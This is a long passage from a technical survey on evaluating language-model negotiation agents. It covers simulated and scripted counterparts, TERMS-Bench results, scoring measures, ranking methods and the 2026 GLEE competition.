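Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with them. If the agents' ranking changes with people, the simulated ranking is a poor guide to how they will do outside simulation. The same approach would work for bargaining, using some games with a large surplus, some with a small one and some with no acceptable deal.

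### Broken limits, revealed values and wrong sums

A counterpart that accepts a deal worse than no deal gives the agent money that a careful opponent would have kept. Suppose Ben usually accepts $45, but in one game out of twenty he accepts $20, which is less than the $30 he would get without a deal. Ana gets $80 instead of $55 in that game, which raises her average by $1.25. A difference of that size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents.

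Several studies have measured how often models break their limits:

| Test | Rate |
|---|---|
| Buyers over budget (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Sellers below cost (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.3% for o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Either role, acceptable price exists (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*) | Below 1% for all five models |
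| Buyers, no acceptable price (same study) | At most 0.4% |
| Sellers, no acceptable price (same study) | 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1 |
| Any serious violation, including invalid moves (*TERMS-Bench*) | 0% to 2.1% across 13 models |

The averages don't show how often a counterpart accepts a losing deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, each pair of models played 200 games in which no price suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while a copy of o3 never did. Part of a strong agent's score may therefore come from pushing weaker counterparts into deals they should refuse.

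The newer models in *TERMS-Bench* were more careful. Seven of the thirteen each played 1,800 games without a serious violation. But they bargained with a program, which may have put less pressure on them than o3 would. Claude Sonnet 5, also a newer model, still made this mistake when it tried to accept losing deals in the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues.

Counterparts also reveal information they should hide. Zhu and colleagues instructed buyers not to mention their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then raised the price towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the list price. This didn't happen with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini or o3.

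*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure in 200 negotiations among three to seven agents. Despite explicit instructions to keep certain facts private, GPT-5 revealed at least part of 25.0% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7%. Most of these disclosures were hints. GPT-5 fully disclosed the private fact in 5.0% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10.2%. Rates could be quite different in a two-player bargaining game, because the groups in *MAGPIE* had to cooperate and the private facts affected which plans would work. GPT-5 also served as the judge and answered a direct question about each secret, which may have made vague hints look more revealing than they were.

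A counterpart can reveal its limit without mentioning it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists the clues: the size of the concessions, their pattern over time, the timing of the replies and the number of rounds. Suppose a buyer offers $60, then $80, then $90. The second raise is half the first. If every later raise is half the one before, the offers will approach

90 + 5 + 2.50 + 1.25 + … = $100

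An agent that notices the pattern can hold out for nearly $100. This tactic takes some skill but won't work against an opponent who concedes less regularly. The evaluator can look for such patterns by plotting the counterpart's offers against its limit.

Revealing information isn't always a mistake. In the supply negotiations of Liang and Xu, buyers who moved first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. The seller could easily tell high demand from low by the size of the request, as it could in equilibrium.

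Miscalculations are harder to count, because they may appear only in the model's private reasoning, as with the bicycle buyer's budget, but a program can find their consequences more easily. It can calculate what each offer is worth to the counterpart, flag any deal beyond the counterpart's limit, and search the counterpart's messages for disclosures of that limit. The evaluator should report the agent's score both with and without the flagged games, because deleting them could be unfair to an agent whose good bargaining caused the mistakes.

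The logs should also separate technical failures from real results. In 35 of the games run by Sadab and colleagues, the requester's connection failed on the first turn and the software counted the game as a win for the holder. Excluding these games changed the main result only slightly, from 47% and 2% to 49% and 1%. But when failures are concentrated in one model, they can make that model look much worse than it is.

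### Whether a stronger model is a harder opponent

Within a model family, larger models seem to bargain better. When Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. A strong model can also be a demanding opponent without causing more negotiations to fail. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles and also had the highest deal rate.

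General ability is a poor guide to how tough an opponent a model will be when the models come from different developers. Claude Opus 4.6 earned more of the surplus than any of the other twelve models in *TERMS-Bench*. But as a holder in the tournament by Sadab and colleagues, it gave away 30.2% of its money, more than ten of the other fourteen agents did. The small Qwen3-8B gave away only 12.4% before its extra training. The instructions allowed gifts that the holder considered reasonable, and the requester was asking for people in need, so Opus may have been charitable rather than easy to outbargain. Either way, its result in *TERMS-Bench* would have been a bad basis for choosing it as a tough opponent in the tournament.

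Success in one role didn't predict success in the other. Across the fifteen agents, the correlation between win rate as requester and win rate as holder was only 0.14. A model that bargains hard as requester may still concede easily as holder, so an evaluator should test the counterpart in the role it will play.

### What simulated counterparts can still support

Simulation is usually cheap, and it lets the evaluator give every agent the same opponents and private values. Despite their findings, Zhou and colleagues consider simulators useful for fast, repeatable experiments and for broad comparisons between models.

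Comparisons between agents can be accurate even when the counterpart's errors make their absolute scores wrong. If the counterpart gives every agent $5 too much, every score is $5 too high, but the differences between agents are correct. The comparison is accurate only if the counterpart makes the same error with every agent, and it may not. Some counterparts reach more deals with agents from their own model family, and some accept losing deals only from the most forceful agents.

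The tournament by Sadab and colleagues gives a rough idea of how risky it is to rely on one counterpart. Requesters differed in general ability, which accounted for 2.05% of the variation in gifts. Some also did unusually well or badly against particular holders, and this accounted for another 3.02%. If these estimates are right, then even with unlimited games, the requesters' scores against one holder would have an expected correlation with their scores against another of only

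2.05 / (2.05 + 3.02) = 0.40

If the evaluator averages over k holders instead, the expected correlation with the averages from a different set of k holders is

2.05 / (2.05 + 3.02/k)

which is 0.77 for five holders and 0.87 for ten. The estimates are uncertain, and agents in an ordinary bargaining game may differ more in ability than these requesters did, which would make their ranking more stable. But if the budget allows 500 games per agent, a hundred against each of five counterparts will usually give a more trustworthy ranking than 500 against one.

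## Using a counterpart whose rules are known

When a language model acting as the counterpart refuses a good offer, the evaluator can only guess why. An evaluator who writes the counterpart's behaviour as a formula knows its limit and the probability of each response, and can work out which side's mistake lost the money. But such a counterpart reacts only to what its formula includes.

### Scripts that concede on a schedule

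Rule-based counterparts are much older than language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces formulas for making concessions to a 1998 paper by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings. The simplest ones look only at the clock. Suppose a seller starts at a price P, has a limit r, and must finish within K rounds. A common rule sets the price in round k at

P − (P − r) · (k/K)^(1/c)

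where c controls the timing of the concessions. With a starting price of $90, a limit of $40 and ten rounds, the rule gives these prices:

| Round | c = 0.2 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $85 | $58 |
| 5 | $88 | $65 | $46 |
| 9 | $60 | $45 | $41 |
| 10 | $40 | $40 | $40 |

*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual names for scripted negotiators, based on when they concede. A Boulware has c below 1 and holds out until near the deadline. A Conceder has a higher c and gives way early. A Hardliner never concedes.

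These scripts still serve as standard opponents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a contest between negotiating programs. In a small tournament in March 2026, Boulware scored 4,686, a steadily conceding script 4,511 and Conceder 4,173, according to the leaderboard of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026). The league's default agent beat all three with 5,155. But it came last, with 1,245, in a much larger tournament against the entrants' own programs, according to the current page of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The league also rewards agents for misleading their opponents, so these scores don't measure bargaining alone.

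This kind of script is a useful but weak first test. All three sellers in the table reach $40 in round 10, so a buyer who waits until then gets the whole surplus. A harder test needs a counterpart that reacts to the agent's offers and doesn't always concede all the way to its limit by the end.

### The counterpart in *TERMS-Bench*

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built *TERMS-Bench* around such a counterpart. The evaluated agent buys or sells one item at a price between 0 and 100, treated here as dollars, over at most ten rounds. Before each game, the software draws three hidden properties for the counterpart:

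- a limit;
- an urgency between 0 and 1;
- a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

The agent knows its own limit, the price range and the number of rounds left. It sees the counterpart's prices and messages and has to infer the rest. Delay doesn't reduce either side's payoff, and both get zero if they don't agree.

When the agent makes an offer, the counterpart can accept it, make a counter-offer or walk away. It never accepts an offer beyond its limit. It accepts an offer within the limit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is higher for better offers, more urgent counterparts and later rounds. The value of g also depends on how much the agent has conceded recently.

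Suppose Ana is a buyer with a limit of $60. The seller has a limit of $40, an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance. Ana offered $20, $26 and $32 in the first three rounds, and the seller's latest price is $70. In round 4, Ana offers $46. With the benchmark's default settings, g has four parts:

- 6 × (46 − 40)/100 = 0.36, because the offer is $6 above the seller's limit;
- 0.50 for urgency;
- −2 × (1 − √(4/10)) = −0.735, because there is still time left;
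- −0.25 × 0.06 = −0.015, because Ana's earlier raises averaged 6% of the price range.

The total is 0.11, so the seller accepts with a probability of 53%. If it refuses, it lowers its price by a fraction of the distance to its limit. The fraction is

0.12 + 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.23

where 0.5 is first the seller's urgency and then the weight a neutral seller gives to Ana's recent concessions. The seller is $30 above its limit, so its price falls by $6.90 to $63.10. The software then adds a random amount, usually within a dollar or two, but never lets the price rise again or cross the limit.

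The same turn goes differently with another stance:

| Seller's stance | Chance of accepting $46 | Next price, before the random amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 63% | $59.74 |
| Neutral | 53% | $63.10 |
| Aggressive | 40% | $67.00 |

The seller's stance matters for Ana because she sees only that the price fell from $70 to $63.10. That fall implies a limit of $40 if the seller is neutral, about $50 if it is conciliatory, and about $1 if it is aggressive. Ana needs several rounds of prices, or a clue from the messages, to tell these cases apart.

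Offers beyond the counterpart's limit become risky from round 5. If Ana offered $35, the seller would walk away about 5% of the time in round 5 and 14% of the time in round 9. An offer of $20 in round 5 would end the game 82% of the time.

### Six families and a separate voice

Zhang and colleagues vary the settings to create six families of counterparts. The agent doesn't know which family it is facing.

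| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | Reflect the stance |
| Taciturn | Mild | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect the stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with erratic prices | Reflect the stance weakly |
| Adversarial | Strongest, with a mostly aggressive stance | Always tense and pressing |

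Candid and Taciturn counterparts bargain by the same formulas and differ only in their messages. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic counterparts. If an agent does better against Taciturn counterparts than against Candid ones, it must therefore be reacting to the difference in messages.

After the formulas have fixed the decision and the price, a language model, GPT-5.2, writes the messages. It receives the decision, a tone, a posture such as "hold" or "pressure", and a summary of the negotiation so far. It can't reveal the counterpart's limit because it never receives it. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) divides the work the same way in a system for negotiating freight prices, where fixed rules calculate every number and a language model at most writes the text. The paper credits the idea to He and colleagues' work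 on separating strategy from wording.

Each agent plays 1,800 games, 100 for each combination of the six families and three situations. In the first situation, a profitable price exists. In the second, one exists and the counterpart is usually more urgent. In the third, no price suits both sides. Agents play buyer and seller equally often and open half of the games. Every agent gets the same limits, stances and other random draws, so no model gets an easier set of games.

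### Calculating a reference policy

Because the formulas are known, we can also calculate how well an agent could have done. The calculation works back from the last round, as in Rubinstein's game, but the agent doesn't know the limit, urgency or stance, so each combination of the three is assigned a probability that is updated after every response. The reference policy then chooses whichever offer, acceptance or exit has the highest expected payoff. It has one advantage over a real agent, because it is given the labels for tone and posture, which a real agent has to infer from a message.

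Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% as much as the reference, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22.2%. To find out why agents fell short, Zhang and colleagues replayed games, first giving the agent the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden properties and then the properties themselves. If the probabilities help, the agent had been inferring poorly from the evidence, and if it still does badly when told the properties, it is failing to act on what it knows.

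The table shows how much each step contributes to the gap between the ordinary agent and the reference policy. The last column shows the gap that remains once the agent knows the hidden properties.

| Agent | Correct probabilities | True properties | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

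The negative number for Opus 4.7 means that it beat the reference policy once it knew the hidden properties. Zhang and colleagues point to rounding in the reference calculation. A simpler explanation is that the policy, as they define it, still has to infer the seller's limit, while the agent has been told it. The last column therefore mixes a difference in skill with a difference in information, and a small number there doesn't prove that an agent plays well. (One of the paper's results tables describes the reference as having full information, which conflicts with the definition.)

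The failure of GPT-4o-mini is clear all the same, and a further experiment confirms it. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini more and more information over 720 games per step. These are the average shares of the surplus that each agent won, without messages from the counterpart, in games where a deal was possible:

| What the agent knows | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary game information | 0.558 | 0.201 |
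| Also the counterpart's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
| Also its family | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its limit | 0.967 | 0.182 |

When GPT-4o-mini was told the counterpart's limit, it could report that limit almost perfectly but failed to act on this information, winning less than a fifth of the surplus.

Finding the counterpart's limit was probably GPT-5's main problem too. Learning the formulas, family, urgency and stance raised its score by only 8 points, while learning the limit raised it another 33. Zhang and colleagues argue that its beliefs were already accurate before it learned the limit, and that the remaining difficulty was acting under uncertainty. But their measure of belief error averages the errors for limit, urgency and stance, and GPT-5 had just been told the urgency and stance. In the main experiment, the stronger models' estimates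 of the limit were typically off by $11 to $13, about half of a typical surplus of $25.

Once an agent knows the limit, the game becomes very easy. In the worked example, Ana could offer $41 in round 4 and repeat it until the end. The seller gains only $1 at this price but accepts it about 45% of the time in round 4 and more often later. Because it never walks away from an offer within its limit, Ana would get a deal worth $19 of the $20 surplus more than 99% of the time. A person might well reject such a lopsided offer all seven times.

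### Results over 1,800 games

Almost all the models reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed greatly in how much they gained from it. The table shows some of the 13 models and the three scripts that Zhang and colleagues tested alongside them. With each offer, a script gives up a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to its own limit. A failed negotiation counts as zero in the surplus share.

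| Agent | Deal rate | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| Script conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Script conceding 10% | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| Script conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |

Doubao would have ranked first among the models by deal rate, but it had the second-lowest share of the surplus.

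GPT-4o-mini lost to all three scripts, mainly because it gave up too soon. It ended 65% of its games by rejecting the counterpart's offer, although a deal was impossible in only a third of the games. In one game, its minimum price as the seller was $30.90 and the buyer's maximum was $51.60. It opened at $90 and walked away after a single counter-offer. When it reached a deal, it won 36% of the surplus, close to the best script's 39%.

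In the games with no acceptable price, only one of the 13 models ever agreed to a deal, and only once in 600 games. The models' judgement explains only part of this, because the counterpart ended many of the games. Claude Opus 4.6 ended just 6% of these games itself and mostly kept bargaining until the counterpart left. *TERMS-Bench* doesn't penalize delay, but an agent that did this for a real buyer would waste time on sellers the buyer could never afford.

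The evaluator can also rate a game's difficulty before anyone plays it, for instance by how small the surplus is and how aggressive the counterpart is. In the hardest fifth of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 dropped seven places, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B took the top two places. A user who expects difficult negotiations would choose a different model from the overall leader.

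Twelve of the 13 models also won a larger share of the surplus from their deals as sellers than as buyers. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at almost 14 percentage points. The counterpart's formulas are symmetric between the two roles, so the gap most likely comes from the agents. They may ask for high prices more readily than they offer low ones, though Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that the price range affected the result.

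### When informative messages lower the score

All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus against Candid and Expressive counterparts than against Taciturn and Strategic ones. One would expect the opposite, since Candid and Expressive counterparts reveal their stance in their messages. The difference ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 points for GPT-5.5, and it was statistically significant for nine of the models.

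Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly wording leads agents to concede too much, while pressure makes them bargain erratically. In a smaller test of three models, removing the messages gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3.6 points, Grok 4.20 gained 4.2 and GPT-4o-mini gained 2.8, though only Grok's gain was clearly larger than chance would explain. In the experiment with extra information, GPT-5 again did slightly better without messages until it learned the limit, but GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse.

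The comparison between families is fair because the formulas stay the same, but it changes both the information in the messages and their emotional tone. A useful further test would keep the friendly or tense wording but assign it at random, so that the tone gave no information about the stance.

The Stochastic family comes close to such a test, and most models did well against it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that something other than noise hurts the agents. However, the erratic prices also make this counterpart more generous. The software doesn't let a seller raise its price, so only the random cuts take effect. If the buyer has not moved recently, a neutral seller $10 above its limit normally lowers its price by $2.60. The Stochastic family's larger random amounts increase that cut to about $3.90 on average. The high scores against this family are therefore weak evidence of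 how well agents handle confusing messages.

### The formulas are assumptions

Zhang and colleagues state that a reference policy is the best way to play only against the counterpart it was calculated for. They say the formulas are based on negotiation research but not estimated from human behaviour. People bargain in less regular ways than these formulas do. *LLM Rationalis?* describes human negotiators as adjusting their opening positions, pace and flexibility to the context and to who has more power.

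Some of the default settings in *TERMS-Bench* would be odd in a person. A counterpart treats an agent as rigid if its latest concession was less than $10 (10% of the price range). The typical surplus is about $25, so a buyer who has just given up a third of it still counts as rigid, and an aggressive counterpart becomes less likely to accept the buyer's next offer.

An agent can also learn patterns specific to the formula its counterpart follows. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, to rewrite GPT-5's strategy instructions after practice games. On 1,800 new games, GPT-5's score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap to the reference. Under this scoring, an agent also gets full marks for leaving a game in which no deal is possible. Some of the new advice would help in most negotiations, such as making smaller concessions as the limit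 approaches. Other advice describes the simulator, such as noting that many negotiations end within one or two rounds. The paper doesn't report testing the new instructions against a different kind of counterpart, so the gain may not carry over.

To check that the ranking didn't depend on invented prices, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 of the models and price histories for 831 Amazon products. The agents saw a product description, a reference price and the range of past prices. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, at 0.710, and GPT-4o-mini stayed last, falling from 0.189 to 0.086. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each fell by 0.10 or 0.11. Informative messages did less harm than before, and three models did slightly better with them.

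The prices came from Amazon, but the limits and the counterpart's behaviour did not. When a deal was possible, the software set the seller's limit below the reference price and the buyer's above it. When no deal was possible, it did the opposite. A buyer could therefore tell that no deal was possible whenever its own limit was below the reference price, which may be why no model agreed to a losing deal in the Amazon version. When a deal was possible, the reference price was always acceptable to both sides, a hint that real buyers and sellers don't get.

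The wider price range also changed how the formulas behave. The typical range grew from $100 to $1,694, while the typical surplus stayed below $30. The acceptance rule divides the counterpart's gain by the price range, so in a typical Amazon game, giving the counterpart the whole surplus instead of none of it raises the chance of acceptance by only about two percentage points. The ranking stayed stable despite the large change in prices, but its stability can't show whether the counterpart resembles a person selling on Amazon.

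A formula also can't respond to an argument. *TERMS-Bench* delivers the agent's messages, but the rules for accepting, countering and walking away use only prices, the round and the hidden properties. If Ana writes that another seller has offered her the same item for $45, the probability of acceptance stays at 53%. An agent that invents a rival offer gets the same score as an honest one, and so does an agent that explains convincingly why the item is worth less. An evaluator could add a term for persuasive messages, but somebody would then have to judge which messages are persuasive, and the counterpart's rules would no longer be fully known.

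## Scoring a negotiation and comparing agents

A bargaining test produces a log of offers, deals and failed negotiations. Evaluators have to reduce this log to a few numbers, and which agent looks best can depend on which numbers they choose.

### Eight measures

In the table, u is the agent's payoff in a game, d its disagreement payoff, v the counterpart's payoff and S the surplus.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
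|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | deals ÷ games with a possible deal | How good the deals were |
| Own payoff | average of u, with u = d after a failure | How much there was to win |
| Share of the surplus | average of (u − d)/S, with 0 after a failure | The size of the stakes |
| Payoff given a deal | average of u over completed deals | Every failed negotiation |
| Joint payoff | average of u + v | Who got the money |
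| Distance from the efficient deals | smallest √((u − u*)² + (v − v*)²) over all efficient deals (u*, v*) | Who got the money |
| False agreements | deals ÷ games with no acceptable deal | How large the losses were |
| Rule violations | games with a violation ÷ all games | How serious the violations were |

Scoring agents by their share of the surplus makes games with different stakes comparable, but a plain average of those shares gives small games the same weight as large ones. An agent that wins all of a $2 surplus and $40 of a $100 surplus has an average share of 70%, although it wins only 41% of the available money.

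In a price negotiation, every deal in a given game has the same joint payoff, so this measure adds little to the deal rate. It is more useful when the players can trade. When Ana and Ben each took three items from their pool, they scored 6 and 5. The nearest efficient deal was (8, 7), at a distance of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8. But giving Ben the whole pool is also efficient, so its distance is zero even though Ana gets nothing.

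*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that, across more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, more capable agents increased joint efficiency and also took more from weaker agents. An evaluator who reported only the joint payoff, and not each agent's own payoff, would miss the second effect.

Games with no acceptable deal need their own score. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, tested an agent against 11 types of scripted opponent. About half of the price negotiations had no acceptable price, and these were scored −1, the worst possible result. The agent's average of −0.251 therefore makes its bargaining look much worse than it was. If exactly half the games had no acceptable price, the agent averaged about +0.5 in the others.

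Rule violations can also reverse a ranking. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct won 16.2% of the surplus as a seller, compared with 4.8% for an untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their deal rates were almost the same. But Llama's error rate for selling below cost was 35.9%, against 14.8% for Qwen3, and its overall reward was lower, at −0.468 against −0.151.

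### What a failed negotiation costs

Suppose two agents play games in which a deal is always possible. Agent X reaches a deal in 99% of its games and wins half the surplus in each deal. Agent Y reaches a deal in 80% of its games and wins 70% of the surplus in each. X has the higher deal rate, while Y has the higher payoff given a deal.

If a failure counts as zero, X averages 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 of the surplus and Y averages 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56, so Y is better. If each failure instead loses the user a share c of the surplus, X averages 0.495 − 0.01c and Y averages 0.56 − 0.20c.

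| Extra cost of a failure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.560 |
| 0.2 | 0.493 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.360 |

The two are equal at c = 0.065/0.19, or about 0.34. With a surplus of $60, as in Ana and Ben's $100 split, Y is the better choice if a failure costs less than about $20.50.

The disagreement payoff should already include whatever the user could get elsewhere, so an extra penalty for failing to agree makes sense only for losses outside the game, such as wasted hours or a damaged relationship. The evaluator should set the penalty before seeing the results, or publish the break-even point and let readers apply their own penalties.

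Somebody who runs a marketplace might prefer X at any penalty. X's counterparts average 0.495 of the surplus, while Y's average only 0.24.

### Comparing two agents fairly

A fair comparison gives both agents the same problems and the same opponents:

1. Draw a set of scenarios, each with fixed values, limits and random seeds, and use them for every agent.
2. Have each agent play both roles in every scenario.
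3. Play each version twice, with a different side opening.
4. Repeat all of this with several counterparts.
5. Calculate the difference between the agents within each scenario, and base the margin of error on those differences.

A comparison between agents can depend a lot on which side opens. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), several Gemini models bought a camera. When the seller opened at $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $432 on average and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $476. When the buyer opened, Pro paid $423 and Flash paid $486. Changing who opened widened the gap between the same two models from $44 to $63.

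Shared seeds remove the luck of drawing easy or hard scenarios. Arnold used shared seeds to compare an agent with and without the modules that estimate an opponent's hidden properties. The average bargaining score was +0.238 with the modules and +0.234 without them, a difference well within the noise. Some chance remains, because language models can still word the same offer differently from one run to the next.

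The last step, calculating the margin of error, is the easiest to get wrong because games in the same scenario share values and limits and so aren't independent. With 50 scenarios, two roles, two openers and five counterparts, each agent plays 1,000 games, 20 per scenario. Suppose Y beats X by an average of 4 points, and the differences between matched games have a standard deviation of 40 points. Treating the 1,000 differences as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, smaller than Y's lead. But if the average differences for the 50 scenarios have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is 1.96 × 15/√50, or 4.2 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

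Statisticians call this clustering the errors by scenario. In one 2026 study, 1,152 games amounted to only 64 independent clusters. Arnold tested whether the moral framing of 9,337 sales messages was related to purchases. Many of the messages came from the same game, and accounting for this lowered the test statistic from 616.7 to 263.5. The relationship was still statistically significant, but a weaker one might not have been.

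Clustering by scenario doesn't account for the choice of counterparts, so the evaluator should still report the results against each one.

### Averages, ratings and the meta-game

Agents can be compared by average score when they have all played the same opponents equally often. A rating, like those used in chess, also works when agents have met different opponents, because it adjusts for the opponents' strength. But a rating describes each agent's strength with a single number, so it can't show that an agent does well against hard bargainers and badly against generous ones.

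Both methods can also reward an agent for exploiting opponents that nobody would use. Here are the average payoffs of three invented agents in games with a surplus of $100:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 90 | 58.3 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 55 | 51.7 |
| C | 10 | 45 | 50 | 35.0 |

A has the best average because it earns $90 against C. But a user who could choose an agent would never pick C, since B earns more against every opponent. With C removed, B also earns more than A against both remaining agents, so every user would pick B.

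Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues apply this reasoning to real agents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They treat choosing an agent as a game, called a meta-game, in which each user's payoff depends on which agents the other users choose. They estimate the payoff table from actual negotiations, then look for its equilibria, which are mixtures of agents from which no user would gain by switching. An agent's regret is how much its user could gain by switching to the best alternative. When everyone else uses B, a user of A earns $45 but could earn $50 by switching, so A's regret is $5.

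Smithline and colleagues compared nine versions of language models, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple scripts, in a game where players divide items and each player's values are private. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both now old, had the best combination of joint payoff and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models showed weaknesses against a rigid script called Tough.

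Their test of fairness was whether either player would rather have the other's items, which is a weak requirement. In the deal where Ana and Ben take three items each, Ana values her own items at 6 and Ben's at 4, while Ben values both sets at 5. Neither would rather have the other's items, even though another deal would be better for both.

The meta-game may have several equilibria that favour different agents, and adding one agent can change them all. The payoff estimates are also uncertain, so Smithline and colleagues used bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data to show how much the result varies. The method also assumes that users know how well each agent does, but the employees in Anthropic's *Project Deal* could hardly tell a strong agent's deals from a weak one's.

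### The GLEE competition of August 2026

ACL's *GLEE Competition* (2026) turned *GLEE*'s games into a public contest. It invited researchers, students and developers to run agents live against other agents and people from 1 to 29 August, with $6,000 in prizes. The agents bargained over money, negotiated prices and played a persuasion game, in which a seller who knows a product's quality recommends it to a buyer over 20 rounds.

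The score compares each payoff with other payoffs from the same role and the same version of the rules. The result is a percentile q between 0 and 1, adjusted for the opponent's strength. The game then receives a rating of

2000 + 8000 · (q − 0.5)

and the agent's own rating moves a small step towards it. A result at the 60th percentile gives a game rating of 2,800. If the agent's rating is 2,000 and the step is 0.2%, it rises by 1.6 points. The displayed rating also starts at 1,000 and approaches the agent's own rating as it plays more games, covering g/(g + 30) of the distance after g games.

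Percentiles make games with different pots comparable, but they distort the value of money. Suppose 20% of earlier players got less than $50, 60% got exactly $50 and 20% got more. An agent that gets $51 instead of $49 rises by at least 60 percentile points, while going from $51 to $90 adds at most 20.

Srivastava and Aqlan therefore based their agent's demands on past payoffs, starting near the 90th percentile and coming down. For 45 hours they also ran a copy that opened with an even split and accepted lower offers early. In one group of settings, opponents accepted 83% of its even splits and 61% of the other copies' 48% offers. The copy still lost 188 rating points per game, or just over two percentile points. Like agent X, it closed deals easily but got too little from them.

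Small differences in the final ratings are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. If results are independent and spread evenly over the percentiles, chance alone gives a rating a standard deviation of about 70 points when the step is 0.2%. Two of Srivastava and Aqlan's agents finished with the same bargaining rules but had ratings of 1,987 and 2,231. The official leaderboard, GLEE Competition (2026), ranked each account by its best agent, so an account that entered several copies of an agent had more chances to get a high rating by luck.

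The opponents also changed. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, report that their agent's bargaining rating rose to 2,431 and then fell by nearly 400 within a day, although its play had not changed. The ratings of their four other agents rose and fell with it. Between 28 August and the close two days later, the agent dropped from 11th of 460 to 96th of 488 in bargaining.

Galat and Rizoiu avoided this problem by testing the agent's old and new rules during the same hours, using a calculation on each game's identification number to choose between them. In price negotiations, a new pricing method raised the average result by 7.1 percentile points over 21,168 games, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 7.7. This is much better evidence than a change in rank, and evaluators could use the same method whenever they can't keep the pool of opponents fixed.

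Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, point out that the rating counts only a player's own payoff, so a deal that creates more value for both sides earns no extra credit. Their winning agent became firm in its demands and rejections, which the rating rewards. It finished with ratings of 2,760 in bargaining, 2,762 in price negotiation and 2,262 in persuasion. A rating of 2,760 corresponds to an average result at only about the 60th percentile.

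GPT-5.5 revised the agent's program between games, but ordinary code made nearly all the final decisions during play. Srivastava and Aqlan's agent used no language model while playing. The competition therefore ranks whole systems, and a high rating doesn't show that a language model can bargain well turn by turn.

### The study of 298,357 games

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, entered five agents and collected 298,357 games between 3 and 17 August. They used fixed rules to sort opponents into seven overlapping profiles, such as collaborative, assertive and manipulative. "Competitive–hardline" was the most common profile in both bargaining (11.0% of games) and price negotiation (44.6%). In bargaining, the seven percentages add up to only about 32%, so at least two thirds of the games received no profile.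 Nobody checked the rules against human judgement.

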